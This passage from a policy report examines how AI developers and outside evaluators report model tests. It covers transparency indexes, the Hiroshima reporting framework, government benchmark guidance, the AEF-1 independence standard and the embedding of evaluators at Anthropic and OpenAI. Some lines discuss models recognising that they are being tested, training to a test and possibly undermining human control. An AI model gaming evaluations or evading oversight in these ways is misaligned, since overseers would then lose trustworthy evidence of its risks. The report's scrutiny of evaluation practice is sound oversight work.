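Changes over time are easier to interpret here than in the Stanford-led index because the institute kept all 35 earlier indicators and added two, both about current harms. Of the eight companies it had also graded in winter 2025, four received a lower overall grade, three received the same grade and Meta received a higher one. The grades still depend on expert judgement, and readers cannot see how much the seven experts disagreed.

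### Missing details in published results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines published test results instead of companies. It assembles 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from company reports, leaderboards and outside evaluators. Most come from tests of ordinary performance, not of dangerous capabilities.

The group checked whether each record included the minimum settings needed to repeat the test. For most tests, these are the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of AI agents, the group also looked for the supporting software, the plan for the run and its limits. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one of these settings. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the agent tests had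 a plan or limits on record.

Reuel and colleagues also checked each benchmark against a list of 28 fields, including purpose, scoring rules, intended uses and known limitations. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of this information. Scores were almost always present, but the context for interpreting them was not.

Only one party had reported a given model's result on a given benchmark in 98.2% of cases, so readers had nothing to compare it with. More than one organisation had published a score for 181 groups of results, and in about half of these the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Differences in test conditions could explain many of the gaps, but readers usually cannot check because the conditions are not reported.

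These figures probably overstate how much companies leave out. The group's software imports results from existing databases and leaderboards, so a temperature setting that a developer mentions only in a system card may never reach the record. For 180 results reported by both developers and outsiders, the developers' records contained 0% of the basic settings on average, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' records. That zero could reflect how the data was imported as well as what developers disclosed. The typical figure of 10.7% has a similar weakness, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the catalogue that supplied most of the background information. The findings are better evidence that test conditions are hard to find than that developers never publish them.

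### When a report goes out of date

Even a complete report on release day describes a system that the developer may soon change. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of models over time on the same 542 biology prompts, which specialists wrote and sorted by risk. Each test measures how many of the hazardous prompts a model refuses and how many of the harmless or borderline ones it answers.

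On 29 October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless and borderline prompts. A week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Over roughly the same month, the share of hazardous prompts that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80%. In an earlier comparison, the share that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 46% to 74%.

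SecureBio attributes these changes mainly to separate filters that block a request before the user gets an answer. A developer can adjust these filters without retraining the model or changing its name. Some variation between runs is normal, but a rise of 19 points in a week, with a matching change in the number of blocked requests, is unlikely to be chance. Most of the other models that SecureBio tracks stayed steady.

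The change to Opus 5.5 probably helped biologists, while the change to Grok 4.7 may have made it less safe. Readers of the models' original cards would not have learned of either change. Anthropic wrote on 9 November that it had continued to reduce the number of harmless requests its filters blocked, but this was in the card for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so someone checking Opus 5.5 would have had to know to look there.

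Developers could add dated updates to existing cards. Google did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it released a new version in May 2025. However, it repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests and relied on the March results for other severe risks. An update should state which tests the developer ran again. Outside monitoring is still useful, because a developer may not announce a change to its filters or may not realise how much the change affected users.

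### Do public scores change what companies do?

The best evidence that outside scores can lead companies to disclose more comes from the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Companies used their reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and some set up internal procedures for compiling the reports. Some of the information was easy to disclose, such as confirmation that they had not used human labour to create training data. But several companies also revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, which they might otherwise have kept secret.

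The effect did not last everywhere. Participation was lower in 2025, and AI21's energy figures were missing. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. They note that all five Frontier Model Forum members they scored ended up in the middle, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish the companies' motives. Customers may matter more than rankings. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

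Public criticism can also lead a company to disclose a specific fact. Google named its outside testers when TIME asked about the parliamentarians' letter, after failing to answer similar questions in April. The press is less clearly responsible for the first model card, because Google had already said it would publish one.

Indexes may have more lasting influence through legislation. Wan and colleagues write that policymakers drew on the index's 2023 edition for the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act, though they run the index and have an interest in saying so. A legal duty to disclose, backed by penalties, can also reach companies that decline to take part in an index. In 2025, 16 of the 23 companies the team contacted declined.

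## Reporting guidance backed by governments

Governments have authority over AI companies, unlike the universities and nonprofits that grade them, and laws now require some disclosure. Governments have also set up voluntary schemes. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, invites organisations to publish reports on how they manage AI risks. A separate network of ten government bodies writes technical guidance for people who test models. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the G7's invitation or the network's guidance.

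### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That December its members adopted a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly. The code had no mechanism for showing whether anyone followed it. In March 2024 G7 ministers promised to develop one with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. It opened the final version in February 2025.

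The questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review for two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The sections covered risk assessment, security, transparency about AI systems, internal governance, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Organisations could write as much or as little as they liked.

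Most of the questions concern an organisation's general practices, not tests of a particular model. One section covers whether the organisation publishes clear reports on what its systems can do and where they fail, and a frontier developer can answer it by linking to its model cards. The framework therefore encourages companies to have model cards but does not specify what a card should contain.

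The OECD released version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is simpler, covers AI agents, and has separate questions for companies that build models and for those that build applications or use AI systems.

### Who has filed reports

Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025. Of the first 24, nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. The filers included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and a preparatory school in South Korea. Bogen and colleagues list the length of each report. Anthropic's had 10 pages, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60.

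By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 more reports, 31 of them on 2 October. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round had filed again, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The 19 newcomers included the Canadian developer Cohere and RATP, the Paris public transport operator. Ten of the newcomers were French, although no French organisation had filed in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris, so French government efforts may explain much of the growth.

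At the launch in May, the OECD named 56 organisations that had pledged to use the new version, but only 21 of them had a 2026 report on the list by 19 November. Those missing included Amazon, which had filed in 2025, and the French developer Mistral, which had never filed. The OECD accepts reports at any time, but these companies missed the 1 September cut-off for its next review. Meta and xAI had neither pledged nor filed.

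A few consultancies take part. Bogen and colleagues identify one in the first round, a German firm called Data Privacy and AI with fewer than ten employees, which used its report to describe how it advises clients. It filed again in 2026. The newcomers that year included Artefact, a French data consultancy, and EuroAIGuard Conseil, whose name suggests it sells advice. Infosys, an Indian technology company that also does consulting, filed in both years. Two much larger French consultancies, Capgemini and Sopra Steria, had pledged reports but not filed by 19 November. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC are not on either list.

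A consultancy's report describes the consultancy's own practices, so it is not evidence about a frontier model. It can also be an advertisement. Bogen and colleagues found that some smaller organisations mixed real content with promotion and used the framework to show off their compliance expertise.

### Who checks the answers

Nobody checks whether the reports that organisations submit to the OECD are true. The *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then confirm that it is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The notice above the published reports carries a broader disclaimer that the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit.

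Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire can be listed with their logos under what the OECD calls the HAIP Brand. The OECD states that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, but a customer who sees an organisation's logo on an OECD page could easily mistake it for either.

The pilot rules let the OECD remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information, acted against its own report or went more than a year without filing. The OECD can easily detect only the last, because it has the filing dates. For the other two, a journalist, employee or researcher would first have to find the discrepancy. By 19 November, all nine first-round organisations that had not filed again had passed the one-year limit.

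### What the reviews found

In September 2025 the OECD (2025) announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. It based this on a review of the first 20 reports, which it had not verified. The review is a useful guide to the practices companies report, but it can't establish how well companies carry them out.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read the first 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had helped design or use the framework. The survey respondents were volunteers recruited through social media and mailing lists, so their answers may not represent the field, but the findings about the reports do not depend on the survey.

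The main problem was that readers could not easily compare the reports. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused mostly on its models. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can change after filing its report.

Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not distinguish measures already in place from those they were planning or trying out. Bogen and colleagues attribute part of this to the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?", so a company could answer yes and add a general description. Some of the best-known model developers gave less detail than they could have and pointed readers to their own policies and system cards.

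Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its donors, and one author had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the review came out. These ties are less worrying because the review did not praise the large developers.

The review recommends minimum expectations for each answer, examples of good reporting, and a statement of which parts an outside auditor has checked. Version 2.0 addresses one of the review's complaints by separating the questions by role. Going further may be difficult, because companies with weak practices have little reason to support comparisons that would expose them. When researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the early participants, they heard objections to their proposal to rank or score the reports.

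### How the technical guidance developed

The Hiroshima framework does not specify how a company should describe an individual test. Governments have worked on that question mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

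Its guidance grew out of a US draft, AI 800-2, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published on 30 January 2026. The draft sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, in which software or another AI model marks the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The centre wrote the draft for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organisations that use AI.

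Two weeks later, the network published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled. At their earlier meeting in San Diego, members had disagreed about how flexible reporting templates should be. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the consensus as preliminary and notes that it reflected much of the American centre's work, including the new draft.

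The network completed its first full guidance document when members met in Seoul in July 2026. Individual institutes published companion posts on some of the questions the members had left open. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, France about what to prioritise when time and money are short, and Canada about what evaluators should disclose. These posts carry less authority than the joint document because each gives only one institute's answer.

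NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026, eight months after comments closed. The international document cites it repeatedly and links to the first draft, so some of that document's advice is based on a draft that could still change. Some commenters wanted substantial changes. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a submission hosted by Princeton's computer science department, argues that evaluators should measure a model's reliability as well as its accuracy.

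NIST is now drafting practices for another type of test, which measures uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's ability to carry out a task. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), was published on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. For biological risks, it could be more important than AI 800-2, since neither STREAM nor the network's document sets reporting rules for human trials.

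### What evaluators should disclose

The *Best Practice* document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It does not cover red-teaming, human trials, the design of new tests or the interpretation of results, and it leaves much of the detail on AI agents to other publications.

Within those limits, the advice is often practical. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they start, and state it in their report. They should report uncertainty and how much reasoning effort they let the model use. They should also report any sign in the model's written answers that it recognised the test, and discuss how this might affect the result. STREAM's summary table does not include this.

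The network tells evaluators to record many other details, such as the model version, the company that hosted the model, the settings that the team tried and rejected, and whether safeguards were on. It doesn't say who should see these records, so an evaluator could keep them private and still follow most of the advice. Good records help auditors, but they help readers of a model card only if someone publishes them.

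The most specific advice is about elicitation. If evaluators adjust their prompts until the model does well on a set of questions, its score on those questions will overstate its ability. The network therefore recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate sets: a handful of questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score.

Counting only some of a benchmark's questions towards the final score makes the score fairer but less precise. If a model gets half the questions right on a 100-question benchmark, its score has a margin of error of about 10 points at 95% confidence. If only 25 questions count, the margin is about 20 points. Applied to the 33-question Deloitte test that Anthropic used in 2025, the rule would leave seven to ten questions. The network acknowledges that its percentages are rough and that the number of questions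 matters more. Small biological tests may be too short for evaluators to follow the advice and still get a useful result.

Canada's institute deals more directly with publication, and its advice is for developers and government testers as well as outside evaluators. In its post on the ISED website, it recommends disclosing the test's purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest, which might arise, for example, if the developer paid for the test. It also says evaluators should describe how far people checked any scores assigned by an AI model.

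The post gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may not be better. The institute specifies that the interval should show how the model would do on a different set of similar questions, and the Canadian advice is clearer than STREAM on this point.

The institute favours openness by default but would withhold dangerous questions, methods for defeating safeguards, and enough test material to prevent later models from being trained on it. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still explain how they created and checked it, and might provide artificial examples. Like the Frontier Model Forum, the institute suggests different levels of access. Its middle level is for governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, whereas the Forum's also includes rival developers.

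### Comparison with STREAM

The table compares STREAM with the two finished government texts on four details that readers need to interpret a score.

| Detail | STREAM | The network's document | The Canadian post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | State which version the team tested | Record the version and the hosting provider | Give the version and any settings that could affect the result |
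| Elicitation | Describe in detail, including tools, limits on time or tokens, and randomness settings | Document what the team tried, what it rejected and why; report reasoning effort | Give prompts and settings as part of the method; withhold ways around safeguards |
| Uncertainty | Give a measure such as a confidence interval; for full credit, also the number of runs | Report standard errors or intervals | Give confidence intervals in almost all cases |
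| Baseline | Describe the people tested and their conditions, or explain why there is no human baseline and offer another comparison | Consider a human or AI baseline, depending on the purpose | Show how the result compares with other models' results |

The texts agree most on uncertainty and least on baselines. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which would arguably satisfy the Canadian post. STREAM would have required the company to report human scores or explain their absence.

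Neither government text has a scoring system or a minimum that a report must meet. Graders can show that a report failed a STREAM criterion, but they would struggle to show that an evaluator had failed to "consider" a baseline. This is partly because the governments wanted to help evaluators do good work in many fields, while McCaslin and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to grade reports in a single field.

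### What government backing adds

Official backing makes it harder for a company to dismiss a request as the preference of a few researchers. By January 2026, 57 countries and one region had joined a group that supports the Hiroshima process. This backing probably helps explain why Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI returned in 2026. Unlike the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the Hiroshima framework also gives no scores, so a company risks less by taking part.

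Governments can also encourage companies to follow reporting guidance by using it when they buy AI systems. NIST lists an agreement between its AI centre and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, to support testing models for a government AI service. If officials asked suppliers to report results according to AI 800-2, a company that wanted the contract would have to do so. Bogen and colleagues similarly recommend that governments count a meaningful Hiroshima report in a supplier's favour. Neither practice appears to have become a general requirement.

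Legislators can also copy voluntary guidance into law, and regulators can use it to interpret vague legal duties. Both are easier when the guidance has been tested, and companies that already follow it have less to change.

Agreement across countries could reduce duplicated work. A developer that sells in ten countries would prefer to describe its tests once, and researchers could compare results more easily if evaluators everywhere recorded the same settings. The network's ten members do not yet agree even on vocabulary. The network uses "capability elicitation" where the American draft uses "performance optimisation". Membership also differs between schemes. Kenya belongs to the measurement network, but as of January 2026 it was one of 13 countries that supported the Hiroshima process while their organisations were ineligible to file reports.

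### The costs of official backing

Ten governments can agree more easily on "appropriate" uncertainty measures than on a required confidence level. With general wording, evaluators with different budgets and purposes can use the same guidance, but a weak report can also pass as compliant. The Hiroshima framework has the same problem on a larger scale, because its questions have to suit OpenAI, a transport company and a school.

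Official guidance also depends on which government is in power. NIST's AI centre opened as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Secretary gave it a new name and mission in June 2025. Its stated aims in the international network now include reflecting "American values" and countering authoritarian influence. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order applies to federal documents and communications. By November the centre had changed its name again, and its draft on uplift, part of a new series of documents, used "SI" in the title.

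The new vocabulary does not make the technical advice any worse, and NIST has kept publishing through both changes. But a company deciding whether to build its reporting around AI 800-2 may reasonably wonder whether a later administration will finish it, replace it or lose interest. The network's document has some protection because the other nine governments could maintain it if the United States withdrew, though they would first have to replace the many passages that refer readers to the American draft.

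None of these bodies can penalise a company for not reporting. The OECD can remove an organisation from its web page for failing to update a report, but this doesn't affect organisations that never filed one. Amazon faces possible delisting because it took part and then missed the annual deadline, while Meta and xAI, which never filed reports, face no consequence under the scheme.

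## AEF-1 and the independence of outside evaluators

A developer that follows any of these reporting standards still describes its own work. Many model reports also cite tests by outside evaluators such as SecureBio, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Readers have more reason to trust these tests because the evaluator does not sell the model. But the developer usually picks the evaluator and decides what it can see, and sometimes what it can publish. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside tests, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent.

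### Who wrote AEF-1, and what it requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1, is a network of organisations that test AI systems. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, founded and chairs the forum, according to the lab's *Governance* page. Transluce's invitation to the public launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

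*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and Charles Foster as AEF-1's first three authors and dates version 1 to 4 December 2025. Stosz is head of governance at Transluce and a former acting director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Foster works on policy at METR, and another AEF-1 author, Samira Nedungadi, works at SecureBio. The people who wrote these rules for evaluations also run evaluations, so they know how a developer can obstruct a test, but they also had an interest in setting conditions that their own employers could meet.

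*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators need enough access to the model, at least the freedom to send it any questions they choose and ideally a view of its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how they present the results. AEF-1 applies these conditions to each evaluation separately, so an organisation could meet them in one project but not the next.

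Under section 2.2 of AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 allows an evaluator to have a conflict of interest if it clearly discloses the conflict. The standard includes a checklist with specific questions about such conflicts, which evaluators answer themselves.

Unlike STREAM, AEF-1 has known users. The Evaluator Forum cites a mental health evaluation by Transluce, a risk report that METR published in May 2026, and SecureBio's published principles. But all three organisations helped write or launch the standard. Use by an evaluator that had no part in AEF-1 would be better evidence that it appeals to the wider field.

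### How SecureBio applies it

SecureBio has published the most detailed account of what following AEF-1 involves. It asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one they will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. SecureBio uses the second version to measure what the model could do if someone defeated the safeguards. When it tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological filters switched off, it found the weakness in refusals that OpenAI then fixed.

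If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited to judge an ability or safeguard, it says so in its public report. It also discloses which model versions it tested, how long it had them, and how any limits on access probably affected its view of the risk. Readers can then give less weight to a reassuring result from an evaluator that had only a heavily filtered model or a few days to work.

SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it makes the model look bad. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological details, and says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

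Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1 and protect its tests from developers. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares each model's scores on those tasks with its scores on the shared tasks. A model that did much better on the shared tasks might have trained on them. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they cannot tune a model to particular questions. These precautions make the scores more believable, but they would not reveal SecureBio's own bias. To judge that, readers depend on its disclosures about funding and other conflicts of interest.

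### Gaps in the conflict rules

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks such disclosures are not enough. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced the money and careers that connect the Evaluator Forum's twelve members to AI companies. He found that investors in those companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, one of the members, had advised OpenAI and worked for a philanthropy that funds work on AI.

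People involved in the project responded by referring Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He was not satisfied, and on 3 December he published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which goes through the standard's conflict-of-interest rules. He complains that AEF-1 takes about 19 pages and cites 39 sources without engaging with the large literature on such conflicts in fields such as medicine. The medical journal editors' policy on conflicts of interest is about a page long.

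Bak-Coleman's clearest objection concerns employment. AEF-1's checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last month, or who hopes to join it next month, could truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman reports that one person on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and that a former OpenAI employee worked on METR's May report, which covered OpenAI. The checklist for the May report, he writes, did not mention the earlier job.

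The wording of the question supports his criticism. But section 2.4 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and talks about a job plainly qualify. His source for those talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report, which suggests that METR disclosed them even though the checklist question did not require it. The Evaluator Forum could easily fix the checklist by asking about the past four years and about any offers or negotiations. This is worth doing because busy people tend to answer only what a form asks.

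Personal ties raise a similar problem. Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then accepts funding from a charity run by their father, an investor in the company. He argues that no specific question on the checklist would cover this. The general duty might, if the evaluator interpreted it conscientiously. METR has volunteered such information. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes its statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges, a blogger, argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and disclosure alone does not meet that objection.

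Bak-Coleman also points out that section 2.2 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not bar its competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines follow a stricter rule. A panel member with ties to a competing company can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

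Gyges also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.2 does not cover a donor's influence, because a donor is not the developer. He gives METR as an example. The main donors behind Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic, and Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR later received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had also funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but admits he cannot prove it. Such a donor would have to influence METR through an intermediary, so this is weaker evidence of bias than a payment from Anthropic would be. Readers would still want to know about it, and an evaluator could list its largest donors' known holdings in a few lines.

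The last gap is the evaluator's hope of future access, which Bak-Coleman argues AEF-1 cannot address. An evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, even if it declares that motive. Adan and colleagues similarly count the ability to continue testing over time as a condition of independence. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, groups that designed the tests but did not control the money, computing power and model access never had more than partial independence. Most of those groups faced more basic shortages than METR does, but METR also depends on others for access to the models. A standard that applies to one evaluation at a time can do little about that dependence.

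### The open letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, a practice known in the field as embedding. He urged other frontier developers to do the same, and the leaders of several other companies also called for embedding.

The Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026). More than 100 people had signed it at publication, and Transluce later put the number above 200. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Joy Buolamwini, whose experience with face recognition helped inspire model cards. All signed in a personal capacity, so the letter does not commit their employers.

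The signatories set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier developers should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
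- Developers should not be able to punish unwelcome findings through lawsuits or loss of funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Several of these conditions go further than AEF-1. For example, the rule against other significant business would bar an arrangement that an evaluator might otherwise only have to disclose.

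### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR and said it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It wrote that evaluators should not hold Anthropic shares. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team also received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI announced its own agreements the following month in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

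| Term | Open letter | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior employees doing similar work | Employee-like, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Evaluators release findings and evidence | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction and delay | A time-limited process, for listed reasons only | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
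| Organisations | Several, covering different risks | METR, with less access for other evaluators | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |

Anthropic comes closer to what the letter calls for on access, and OpenAI comes closer on the range of organisations. Accenture is a doubtful choice under the letter's first condition, because a large consultancy may well have other business with a developer whose products its clients use. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could matter as much as redaction if the assessors have to agree to any delay it requests. A long delay would leave users waiting for information, as they did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

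The end of Anthropic's veto was a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older terms, which let Anthropic block their review or redact any part of it. They saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions when the company checked the review before publication.

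METR had much deeper access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this right covers nearly all the evidence. A developer may also want to remove more when an evaluator has better access.

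Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The letter would allow redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, security or public safety. Anthropic's reason might fit, but outsiders can't check how much of the missing evidence it covers. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where they are relying on METR's word.

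METR also remained free to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which it probably would not have published if it only wanted to please Anthropic.

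That disagreement counts against the harshest version of Gyges's case, which he published a month before Anthropic announced the terms. He had argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because of its social and financial ties to the company, its small staff and its lack of legal power. His objections about staff and legal power still apply. METR had about 35 employees, so the six people at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff, and they are assessing a company that employs thousands. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask the evaluators to leave.

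Written terms could reduce that weakness. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the company cannot restrict access after a worrying finding. According to the paper, developers may need security measures such as company-managed devices and activity logs, but too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the review. METR's use of Anthropic's equipment involves this trade-off, because it helps keep secrets inside the company but could also let the company see what the evaluators are working on.

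### Access, evidence and the case for auditing

The title of a September 2026 Brookings article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, is a useful warning about these arrangements. Evaluators can spend months inside a company and still not know how dangerous its models are. In METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain. More access would not necessarily have resolved that uncertainty. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has similarly argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face was in early talks to evaluate Anthropic.

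Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science. She points out that companies make no standard claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or reject. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on a test might mean only that training taught the model to do well on it. She argues that standards cannot develop if outsiders have to rely on opaque judgements, so the evidence itself should be public.

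In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues argue that outside bodies with secure access to non-public information should verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices. A model report, however long, contains only what the developer chose to write and believed to be true. The Volkswagen case supports their argument because the company had rigged the emissions tests.

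The paper describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. According to a summary by RockCyber, a cybersecurity site, the paper recommends the first level as the baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and treats the third and fourth as not yet feasible. The paper also found that even the best outside assessments lacked the independent access to non-public information that is normal in established industries. Anthropic's October terms narrow that gap for METR. Brundage directs AVERI, which exists to promote work of this kind, so he has a professional interest in the idea's success.

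Cotra's objection is strong against audits that claim to certify a model as safe, but much weaker against audits of facts. An auditor does not need a mature science of AI risk to check whether a developer ran the tests it described, left out its highest score or tested the same version that it released. For example, METR found a gap in Anthropic's checks of its training environments. Factual audits could also catch the undisclosed benchmark changes that STREAM's graders miss. An auditor can also give an opinion on whether a model's overall risk is low, but for now that opinion is only as good as the published reasoning behind it.

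### What an evaluator's name vouches for

The Frontier Model Forum lists three uses for third-party assessments: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. If one specialist firm wrote a single test and another group reviewed the developer's whole case for release, a sentence in the model report thanking both for their help would not let readers tell their roles apart.

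An evaluator's name in a model card shows at least that the organisation had some part in the work. If the evaluator publishes its own report, it also vouches for the results there, for the versions and conditions it describes. In either case, it does not vouch for the rest of the developer's card or for the developer's choice of which findings to quote. Nor does its name show that the testing came before the release, since the UK AI Security Institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only afterwards.

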